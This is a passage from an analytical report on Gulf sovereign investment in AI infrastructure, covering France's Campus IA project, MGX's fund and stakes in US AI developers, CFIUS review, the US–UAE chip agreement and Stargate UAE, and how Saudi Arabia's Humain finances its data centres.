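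The project company, Campus IA, published its business model for a public consultation. It buys and prepares the land, builds the high-voltage connection, fibre links and roads, and then charges data-centre operators and users for power, security and maintenance. It is more like the landlord of an industrial estate than a cloud company. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025) puts the cost at about €50 billion for the whole campus and €8 billion for the first phase. The money is to come from shareholders' capital, later fundraising and bank loans. The €50 billion works out at about €36 billion per gigawatt, so it must include the chips, many of which the tenants will presumably buy.

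The same document presents Bpifrance as the guarantee that the project serves French interests, giving the state a "surveillance" role and direct influence. The shareholdings suggest a weaker position. According to *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France's flagship "sovereign" data center project* (Petitjean, 2026), MGX holds 70% of the project company, Bpifrance 25%, Nvidia 4% and Mistral 1%. An MGX executive, Thibaud Desfossés, runs it. Petitjean writes for a group that campaigns against corporate power and is openly hostile to the project, but the percentages come from official filings in the French company register.

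With 70%, MGX can win any ordinary vote alone and would also clear a two-thirds threshold. Bpifrance can veto a decision only if the shareholders' agreement gives it that right, and the partners keep the agreement confidential. People who attended the public meetings told Petitjean that the developers refused to discuss the state's rights, calling them trade secrets. France keeps its powers as the host country regardless of the agreement.

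Mistral's position is almost the reverse of Bpifrance's. Its 1% of the shares alone would give it almost no say, but in June 2026 it signed a contract as the first customer for up to 200 MW of computing capacity. The first stage of the grid connection is 240 MW, so Mistral could use nearly all of it once cooling and losses are counted.

By late 2026 the project had most of its permits, and its first opponents had gone to court. Révolution Énergétique's *Un raccordement électrique express pour le mégaprojet de Campus IA français* gives the power schedule agreed with the grid operator RTE: 240 MW at the end of 2027, 700 MW before the end of 2029, and 1,400 MW eventually. The construction group Eiffage won a contract of more than €120 million for the substation and shared works, according to Boursorama's *Eiffage obtient un contrat de 120 millions d'euros*. The project received its environmental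 permits on 29 July 2026 and its building permit on 28 August. A separate special purpose vehicle holds the operating permits for each of the first three data centres.

Work is due to start in September 2026 and the first phase to open in early 2028, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), the timetable from the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. Archaeologists are due to dig on 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. Blot reports in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données* that opponents had filed six legal challenges by October. French courts can take years over such cases, so an early 2028 opening looks optimistic.

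In June 2026 the partners expanded the plan, announcing a second French site and a goal of up to 3 GW nationwide, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026). They did not say where the site would be.

### MGX Fund I

MGX also invests outside investors' money. On 1 July 2026 it announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion, and had already invested in 14 companies. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) repeats MGX's description of the investors as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, but does not name them. Bu's (卜) *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* cites people familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg that the investors include sovereign funds from the region and pension funds, and that Abu Dhabi had never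 before raised outside money on this scale.

This model lets Abu Dhabi control more with the same amount of money. In a private fund of this kind, the manager normally chooses the investments and votes the shares, and the outside investors do neither. If Abu Dhabi and outside investors each supplied half of a fund that took the one-third stake in the earlier example, Abu Dhabi's own money would be 5% of the project's capital, but its manager would cast a third of the votes. MGX has not disclosed how much of the $49 billion came from Abu Dhabi, so the public cannot calculate the real percentage.

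Outside money also somewhat limits what the manager can do. A ministry can accept a poor return for a political purpose, but a manager who did that with a pension fund's savings would risk lawsuits and struggle to raise a second fund. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year, which gives it reason to care about raising a second fund.

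### Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX has invested in three of the leading American AI developers. It bought into OpenAI in 2025, when the company was worth $300 billion, and co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. It co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion round in May. In January 2026 it took part in a $20 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which then merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

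Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and has also invested in xAI. Saudi money went mostly to xAI. Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company in which the Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns a minority stake, bought shares in 2024, and the PIF's AI company, Humain, invested $3 billion in early 2026. Those holdings are now shares in SpaceX. Wallstreetcn reported that Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds committed billions more when SpaceX went public in June 2026.

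The developers and the funds have mostly not disclosed the size of these holdings, but the valuations suggest that new purchases are small in percentage terms. OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that price, $1 billion buys 0.08% of the company, and the whole of MGX Fund I would buy less than 4%. At the 2025 valuation, $1 billion bought 0.33%, before later rounds diluted it. A fund can dominate a $10 billion data centre with $1.5 billion, but even $45 billion would not bring it close to dominating OpenAI.

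### What a shareholder can ask for

Shareholders have votes and a share of the profits, but they must negotiate for most other rights, and what they get depends on how much the company needs the money.

A large investor may get a seat on the board, where its director sees budgets, contracts and strategy and votes on them. Directors must act in the interest of the company, and in the United States they can face lawsuits if they serve the investor that appointed them instead. A board observer receives the same papers but cannot vote. Smaller investors in private companies often receive regular accounts and the right to buy shares in the next round. None of these rights entitles a shareholder to see model weights or training methods.

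Vetoes usually protect the value of the investment. For example, an investor may be able to block a sale of the company or the issue of new shares that rank ahead of its own. A financial investor would rarely get a veto over which models a developer trains or whom it serves. A fund that wants priority access to computing for its home country has to contract for it separately, as Mistral's 200 MW shows.

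OpenAI and Anthropic also limit what ordinary shareholders' votes can do. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's commercial company, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose the majority of Anthropic's board. An investor in either company has the most influence before the next fundraising, when it can decline to take part. A refusal could matter a good deal to OpenAI, which had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres by July 2026, as Deutscher notes. The Gulf funds are among the few investors that can supply several billion dollars at short notice.

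Most terms of the Gulf stakes are unpublished, including the class of shares, the information rights and any side agreement on computing. Press accounts of MGX's investments in the three developers mention no board seat, which suggests that it has none but does not prove it. Stock market listings will make some of this public. Anthropic has filed to go public and OpenAI plans to do so in 2027. American rules require a company to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares, though a Gulf fund could easily stay below that threshold.

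### The American review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases for risks to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, certain infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can do so if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A leading AI developer probably falls into at least one of these three kinds of business, but an ordinary data-centre company may not.

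Most filings are voluntary, but a fund must file if a foreign government has an interest of at least 49% in it and the fund acquires at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. Because the 25% threshold counts votes, the fund in the earlier example would cross it with only 10% of the capital. If a fund is controlled by a general partner that manages it, the 49% threshold applies to the government's share of the general partner, so raising money from outsiders would not by itself take a state's fund below it.

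The committee has 45 days for a first review and usually 45 more for an investigation. It can approve a deal on conditions, for example that the investor's staff stay out of certain sites or that only American citizens handle certain data. It can also send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal and can order an investor to sell shares it has already bought.

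These rules favour passive investors, because a fund that accepts a small stake with no board seat, no technical information and no say in decisions avoids the review almost entirely. A company that builds a new data centre on an empty site also usually avoids it, because it is not buying an existing business, although the committee can examine purchases of land near military bases and some other sensitive places. The review is not designed to control who rents computing time, and the fund's home government could rent it through another company.

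In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review process for investors from allied countries, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. G42 had already accepted much the same condition to get chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States keeps its cases confidential, so unless the parties disclose the details, outsiders cannot tell whether it reviewed a particular Gulf stake or what conditions it set.

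### The dispute over taking the money

Anthropic had the most public difficulty deciding whether to accept Gulf investment. In 2024 it declined Saudi money during the sale of Anthropic shares that had belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as CNBC reported and The American Bazaar later noted. The largest block went to a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, so Anthropic already had a Gulf shareholder when WIRED published a message to staff from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in July 2025. Amodei wrote that the company would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

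Amodei conceded that seeking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators. The principle that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success was, he wrote, "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. The company would seek narrow, purely financial deals to limit the investors' influence, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*.

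The message also gave many of the reasons to refuse the investment. Amodei warned that investors could gain soft power through the prospect of more money in later rounds alone, and might ask for other things in return, such as large data centres in the Gulf. He had opposed those because he thought authoritarian governments should not control such an important part of the AI supply chain. He had also argued in public that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, which is harder for a company to insist on if it depends on autocrats for capital.

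Petitjean adds objections specific to MGX. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, was security adviser during Project Raven, an Emirati operation that spied on dissidents and human-rights activists, and Petitjean writes that he was directly involved. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a Trump family company. Many observers saw this as a way to win favour at the White House. Because the president has the last word on foreign investments, the payment weakens confidence in the review meant to restrain funds like MGX, even though it does not show that MGX received anything in return.

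The usual defence of taking the money is that rivals would take it anyway, and in 2025 this was true, since OpenAI and xAI already had. If Anthropic had refused, the Gulf funds would still have owned parts of the leading developers, and Anthropic, which had publicly worried the most about this, would have had less to spend on chips. But every company can use this argument at every step, including when an investor asks for more than shares. Amodei saw this problem in the case of data centres and wanted the government to forbid them to everyone, because no company could hold back alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. An investment rule that applied to every company, such as a public limit on the rights that state funds may hold in AI developers, would solve the problem in the same way.

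The claim that Anthropic needed Gulf money in particular is harder to judge, and probably weaker now than it was. AI companies had raised a record $416.6 billion in 2026 by early July, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited by NDTV, and most of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic. MGX co-led or joined two Anthropic rounds worth $95 billion in total, but the amount it contributed is not public. The terms are not public either, so outsiders cannot check whether the deals stayed as narrow as Amodei promised.

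## May 2025: the US–UAE agreement and Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, which combines American chips for the UAE with Emirati investment in American data centres and stricter security rules. They also announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The best-known term of the deal, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, comes from people who spoke anonymously to journalists about a draft, and does not appear in any statement the American government published.

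### Published and reported terms

The US Department of Commerce published the terms in the four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The United States promises to support a 1 GW data centre within the planned campus, subject to American security standards, and both governments promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect against diversion, in which chips or access to them reach someone the United States has not approved. The campus's computing capacity is for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according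 to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Two sources told Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025) that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle, would get the rest. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported the same quantities in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. Their sources expected G42 to end up with the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it.

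| Term | Published | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No number | 500,000 a year until at least 2027 |
| G42's share | Not mentioned | 20%, or 100,000 a year |
| Investment in the United States | Data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | A similar American facility for each one G42 builds; in later reports, dollar-for-dollar matching |
| China | Not named in the AI terms | The UAE cuts its AI ties with China |
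| Users | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | American companies get 80% of the chips |

Both reports described a draft that could still change. A working group was to decide later what counted as an advanced chip, which would determine how much computing power 500,000 chips provided. The published terms guarantee no quantity and exporters still needed licences, so SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* overstated the figure when it called it "a guaranteed import quota" that same month. If the chips were all GB300s, 500,000 would use about one gigawatt, so the reported annual quota would take about five years to fill the five-gigawatt campus.

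The published terms also leave unclear how the investment promise would be measured. They compare the size and power of data centres, while Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes matching by the dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, 5 GW of data centres would cost about $190 billion. Under dollar-for-dollar matching, the UAE would have to invest as much in the United States as it spent at home. Under matching by size and power, a fund that supplied 10% of the capital could match all 5 GW for $19 billion, if "finance" includes a minority stake and the governments count the whole site.

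The limits on Chinese ties are the least documented part of the agreement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the promise to cut AI ties with China as a condition of access to American chips. EnterpriseAM reported talks about keeping Chinese AI companies out of data centres with American tenants. One option was "data embassies", cloud zones exempt from local data laws. The UAE has not closed its market to Chinese companies. Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. The promise therefore seems to cover G42 and the sites that hold American chips, but not every cloud company in the country.

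The governments also promised to set up a working group within 30 days to implement the agreement and monitor progress. The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months later, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. At the meeting, American officials called their commitments "ironclad" but made access to chips depend on "demonstrable security compliance".

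### The campus and its first gigawatt

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE–US AI Campus, although press reports often confuse the two. The campus is planned to have 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster, and construction began with its first 200 MW. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others about the other 4 GW, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). Officials have since considered spreading that capacity over several sites because of Iranian attacks.

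Six companies announced Stargate UAE on 22 May 2025. Their joint statement, published as SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), divides the work as follows:

- G42 builds the cluster, through its data-centre company Khazna.
- OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The statement does not say which of them does what.
- Nvidia supplies GB300 systems.
- Cisco supplies network equipment and "zero-trust" security, which checks every user and device at each connection instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.
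- SoftBank takes part, but the statement gives it no task and no sum of money.

G42 is paying for the buildings, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). At Epoch AI's prices, a gigawatt site costs about $12 billion excluding servers and network. The partners have not announced who will pay the other $26 billion for that equipment.

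Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips and lists OpenAI as their user. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year is almost exactly what the first 200 MW needs, which is consistent with G42 owning them. G42's ownership is less consistent with the plan for the full gigawatt, because G42 would need about five years to fill it from that share alone. To finish sooner, the partners would need either chips from the American companies' share, perhaps bought by Oracle, or the looser export rules that G42 obtained in 2026.

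If G42 does own the chips, it has more than it had in Condor Galaxy, the network it financed with Cerebras. Condor Galaxy's first machines were in California, while these would be in G42's own building in the UAE. But American companies would still run them, and G42 probably could not replace those companies without losing American approval for its next chips.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, called the project "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure" that would let every Emirati government agency and company connect its data to the most advanced models. Under the service he describes, an agency could send questions to OpenAI's model, but it would have no right to a fixed number of chips and could not train its own model on them. The published terms reserve no capacity for the Emirati state, although G42's own cloud business could qualify as an approved provider.

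The public offer of ChatGPT is also vaguer than early reports suggested. The IEEE ComSoc blog wrote that an enhanced version would be free nationwide, but OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and did not mention a price.

Several terms that would show who controls the cluster are not public:

- how long OpenAI has committed to use it, and at what price
- whether OpenAI must take more than the first 200 MW
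- who bears the loss if the United States delays or refuses chips
- whether the Emirati government can claim capacity in an emergency

OpenAI's commitment has become the most important of these. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that since the announcement, the company has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites and the campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI told them that it was still making good progress in the UAE, and a change of name is weak evidence that a customer is leaving. But Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned in the same article that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". G42 would bear that loss if it has paid for both the buildings and the chips.

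### Whether it is running, and what it costs

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 MW was running. The partners had originally promised it for 2026. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, narrowed this to the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By September 2026 Khazna was promising the fourth quarter, still within the original target.

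Epoch AI's page on the project, updated on 18 November 2026, gave its current capacity as zero and projected that the first two buildings would open around 1 December. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site was a year old and showed two unfinished halls, and it estimated the opening date partly by comparing them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW in 2026, a figure no other source supports. The embassy also quotes the ambassador as confirming in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country, but does not say where they went.

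The 200 MW first phase alone would increase the UAE's operating data-centre capacity by 42%. The country had 476 MW in operation in 2026, according to an industry report that Al Bayan obtained.

Epoch AI's median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt looks too optimistic. It assumes that construction of eight more 100 MW buildings began around the end of 2025 or soon after, and that each takes about 18 months. But the report in Al Bayan counts only 417 MW under construction in the whole country, including the first phase. Unless that figure omits a large part of the campus, construction had not begun on most of those eight buildings by November 2026, and the full gigawatt could hardly be complete before the middle of 2028. G42's forecast in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), three years from October 2025, is more plausible.

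The same industry report gives a target of 250 MW a quarter after the first phase. At 18 months per building, that pace would require about 1.5 GW under construction at any time, more than three times what the country has now.

Published cost figures range from $7.6 billion to $37.9 billion, largely because they describe different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Well over $10 billion" | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, May 2025 | Similar projects in the United States |
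| About $20 billion | Cabral, on forecasts from spring 2025 | Unclear |
| More than $30 billion | The UAE's AI minister, January 2026 | The 5 GW campus, as reported |
| $30 billion | Reuters, September 2026 | The 1 GW cluster |
| $7.6 billion | Epoch AI | The first 200 MW, with chips |
| $37.9 billion | Epoch AI | The 1 GW cluster, with chips |

The $10 billion figure comes from American projects, which the article gave for comparison because G42 and OpenAI had not disclosed a cost for Abu Dhabi. The $30 billion figure fits only the single gigawatt, but The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) again applied it to the whole campus in late November.

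### The state as power supplier

The Emirati state's least visible contribution is electricity. The joint statement promises the campus nuclear, solar and gas power, which differ in how much new supply they add.

The gas plant at Al Dhafra is the most closely linked to the project, because the state is building it specifically for data centres. Its 1 GW could supply the first 200 MW several times over, but not quite all of Stargate UAE, which needs about 1.18 GW including cooling and conversion losses.

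The second new source is Masdar's solar and battery project, due in 2027. It combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, according to Andrea Zanon in The National. Delivering 1 GW around the clock takes 24 GWh a day. The panels can produce that in the equivalent of 4.6 hours at full output, plus slightly longer to cover battery losses. Fully charged, the batteries can supply 1 GW for 19 hours, longer than any night in Abu Dhabi. Several dusty or cloudy days in a row would still leave a gap for other power plants to fill.

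Nuclear power comes from four reactors at Barakah, with a capacity of about 5.6 GW. They run day and night, which suits data centres, but they already supply homes and industry. If the state assigned their output to the campus, other plants would have to supply those users.

The two new projects add 2 GW, about 0.8 GW more than Stargate UAE needs. If the whole campus had 5 GW of computing load, it would need 5.9 GW, so the state would have to supply almost 4 GW more. Given the pace of construction, the campus does not need that power soon, but a large power plant takes years to build and the campus would need several.

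Cheap electricity saves a data centre little relative to its total cost. Al Bayan reports electricity prices for data centres of about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai. At 70% use, electricity for a gigawatt of computing load would cost about $500 million a year in Abu Dhabi and $790 million in Dubai. The difference is a little over 3% of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt data centre costs each year. Opening the site several months late would cost far more, because the chips would lose value while idle.

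This supports Zanon's argument that joint planning matters more than cheap energy. State-backed companies plan both the power supply and much of the demand, so the state can time a power plant to match a data centre.

The same system gives customers less choice. The UAE does not allow companies to buy power directly from a solar or wind farm, as Zanon notes, and adds renewable power only through auctions run by the utilities. An American cloud company that has promised its investors clean electricity therefore depends on the state to provide it. The state also decides which data centres get power first if supply runs short.

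### The argument for the agreement

The Trump administration argued that if the United States did not supply the Gulf with AI technology, China would. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped lead the talks, wrote that American companies were "no longer the only game in town", as Hawkins and colleagues reported. He believed the country that attracted partners fastest would win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region.

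The UAE's record partly supports this argument. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment to keep its access to American chips. The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said of American technology, "We are not hedging." A country that builds its power plants, software and training around Nvidia's systems would find it expensive to change suppliers later.

The administration's claim about a Chinese alternative was much weaker as a reason to hurry in 2025 than as a forecast for the end of the decade. The UAE was negotiating for better AI chips than Huawei's, and for at least two and a half times as many as the American government estimated Huawei could make that year. Huawei was trying to sell chips in the Middle East, and some American officials feared it would benefit from delays to the agreement, according to a July 2025 Wall Street Journal report quoted on the IEEE ComSoc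 Technology Blog. Huawei could have won some orders, but it could not have supplied a gigawatt campus.

### Chips and computing time reaching China

Critics feared that someone could smuggle the chips from the UAE to China, or that a Chinese company could rent computing time on them in the UAE. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any deal went ahead. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would ever separate completely from China, and the CIA had considered the company a serious security threat in 2023, according to Quartz.

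These worries affected the outcome. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had discussed cutting off G42's direct access to chips and that the Commerce Department did not then plan to approve any for it. A week later, in late July, The National (2025) wrote that there was no sign of the criticism gaining support in the White House or the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware reported that the first licences under the agreement went to American operators and none to G42. G42 received approvals later.

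Smuggling is the easier of the two risks to control at a site like this. An inspector can count the roughly 1,400 racks in the first phase, and an American operator would notice if one stopped responding. Small servers sold through resellers would be easier to smuggle.

Rented computing time is harder to police because only data crosses a border. A Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, train a model in Abu Dhabi and download the weights. To guard against this, the agreement includes identity checks on customers. G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture, which the UAE Embassy describes as letting American partners see in real time how the UAE uses American chips. The system tracks each workload cryptographically and checks the end user's identity. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, called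 it "incredibly positive".

The system could give American officials more information than they usually have about exported chips. But Helberg also called it voluntary, and G42, the company under suspicion, is building it. Cryptographic records can show that an approved account ran a job and that nobody altered the record afterwards, but they cannot by themselves rule out that the account's owner was acting for somebody else. Neither government has published an independent test of the system.

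The campus had no chips yet in 2025, so neither side could use it to settle the matter. Critics pointed to G42's past ties, while supporters relied on its promises. Having American companies operate most of the capacity reduces the risk considerably, since a company such as Microsoft or Oracle faces prosecution at home if it breaks export law. The remaining risk is greatest in the share that G42 runs for its own customers.

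### Moving AI capacity abroad

Other critics objected to the location, regardless of who the customers were. Almost all AI computing power was in the United States and China in 2025, and Reuters judged that the Gulf could become a third centre if all the proposed deals went ahead. An authoritarian government could then tax, seize or cut power to part of the computing capacity behind the most advanced models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had opposed large data centres in the Gulf for this reason.

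Supporters replied that the UAE would pay for at least as much capacity in the United States. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, said he did not know how America could win the AI race without partners that had money and energy and would invest "dollar for dollar" in the United States. McGurk is not neutral, because he advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. G42's record also gives the supporters' argument some support. The company had built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (March 2026), but that was before the first phase in Abu Dhabi had opened. To keep the same ratio after finishing Stargate UAE, G42 would need more than 4 GW in the United States.

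Whether the campus takes capacity away from the United States depends on what is in short supply. If chips are scarce, every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre does not get, regardless of Emirati funding. If electricity is the limit, chips that would have waited for an American grid connection can be put to use sooner in the Gulf, and total capacity rises. Zanon argues that the main shortage has moved from chips to electricity, which makes this part of the objection weaker than it was when the governments signed the agreement but does not address the concern about who controls the site.

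Electricity and capital are better reasons to build in Abu Dhabi than its location, which the UAE also presents as an advantage because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km. Being closer to users makes little difference to most AI services. A signal in optical fibre covers 3,200 km in about 16 milliseconds, compared with roughly 65 milliseconds for the 13,000 km between Washington and Mumbai. An Indian user served from Abu Dhabi instead of Washington would save about a tenth of a second on a round trip, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer.

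Trump, who had announced the agreement, revived the argument in November 2026 by threatening to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, The National reported. Such a tax would fall on companies like Microsoft and Oracle, not directly on G42. It could leave more of the campus to Emirati operators, which would weaken the American control that supporters had used to defend the agreement.

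## May 2025 to November 2026: Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's Qai

Saudi Arabia put nearly all of its AI business into one company, Humain, whereas Abu Dhabi divides its own among several, including Khazna, G42 and MGX. The Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched Humain in May 2025, just before President Trump's visit to Riyadh. Humain builds data centres and rents them out, sells computing time and access to AI models, and buys shares in AI developers. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is its chairman. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously led the technology arm of the state oil company, Aramco, according to *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026).

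Most of Humain's intended customers are foreign. In August 2025 Amin told Semafor that the company had sold all the capacity it had running or under construction, but he did not say how much that was. Only about 1% of its customers were in Saudi Arabia. The country is therefore treating computing power largely as an export, which it hopes to produce cheaply with its own energy and land.

### Two state owners

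Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, and the PIF kept 51%. Aramco is contributing about SAR 9.9 billion ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026 and transferring AI, computing and digital assets, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia’s AI Capabilities*. The cash goes to Humain, which can spend it on construction. Humain would be worth about $5.4 billion based on the cash alone, assuming Aramco paid a fair price. The true figure should be higher because the contribution also includes the transferred assets, whose value has not been published.

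EnterpriseAM reports that Aramco also plans to use Humain's services across its own operations, which gives Humain a large domestic customer. The purchase changes little about who controls Humain, because both shareholders belong to the same state, but it does spread the cost. The PIF has told its companies to draw less money from it, according to Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026).

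Amin says he matches construction to customer demand, as a private developer would. But he also told Martin that he would "absolutely accelerate" if the crown prince, who chairs Humain, asked him to. Outside investors therefore have to allow for the chance that the crown prince will want more data centres than customers have ordered.

### How Humain pays for data centres

Amin puts the cost of a data centre at $11 to $12 million per megawatt. His figure is close to Epoch AI's $12 million for everything except servers and network, so it almost certainly leaves out the chips. At Amin's price, Humain's target of 3 GW by 2030 would cost $33 to $36 billion. The servers and network would add $78 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Amin's first public estimate, which EnterpriseAM reported in May 2025, was $77 billion for 6.6 GW. That works out at the same price per megawatt, so it must leave out the chips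 too.

Humain wants its shareholders to supply 30% of the money and outsiders 70%. Amin said in September 2026 that it was getting close to that ratio. The main published sources are these:

| Source | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion | Purchase complete, cash payable during 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Loan agreements signed |
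| Blackstone, through AirTrunk | About $3 billion | Announced in October 2025; Amin describes it as committed |
| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion at first | Planned, subject to regulatory approval |

Together they total about $8.8 billion, a quarter of what the buildings for 3 GW would cost. This does not include the PIF's own money.

In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state development lender, offered Humain up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, but HUMAIN (2026) described the terms as non-binding. The loans the two signed in November come to a little over half that amount, and Arab News gives their purposes.

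The first loan, of up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293 million), is for chips with a computing load of about 25 MW. At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and network for 25 MW cost $650 million, so the loan would cover less than half. The second, of up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373 million), is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. That is about 3% of the cost of a 1 GW site excluding servers, but no data centre can open without a grid connection. Private investors are reluctant to pay for a large connection before they know who will use it, so it makes sense for a development lender to finance one. Infra's chief executive said he wanted to unlock investment "well beyond Infra's own commitment".

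Humain would use the planned $2.5 billion fund to raise debt and equity for a 250 MW data centre, according to Middle East AI News (2026). That is $10 million per megawatt, nearly enough to pay for the whole building. A separate fund would pay for the chips. The split makes sense because few investors want to finance a long-lived building and fast-ageing chips on the same terms.

Al Moammar Information Systems (MIS) is the contractor for the 250 MW, and reports of its contract's value differ widely. EnterpriseAM gives SAR 8.8 billion, about $9.4 million per megawatt, which fits a complete data centre. Middle East AI News gives an estimate of $501 million for a 12-month design-and-build contract, about $2 million per megawatt, which could cover only part of the work.

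The American investment firm Blackstone is investing through AirTrunk, a data-centre company it owns with Canada's public pension fund. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported that AirTrunk and Humain plan to finance, develop and operate sites together. Humain would therefore share control over the sites' operation as well as their cost.

### Borrowing against customer contracts

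Customer contracts are meant to bring in most of the remaining money. Amin told Martin that lenders first ask who will buy the capacity and on what terms. He said Humain had borrowed against agreements with some of the world's largest technology companies (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*).

Suppose an American cloud company agrees to rent a 100 MW building for 15 years. At Amin's upper price, the building costs $1.2 billion. The chips cost about $2.6 billion more, which the tenant pays, as Humain's largest customers do. Humain uses the lease to raise 70% of the building cost, or $840 million, from banks and investors, who expect the rent to repay them. Humain and its shareholders have to provide only the remaining $360 million.

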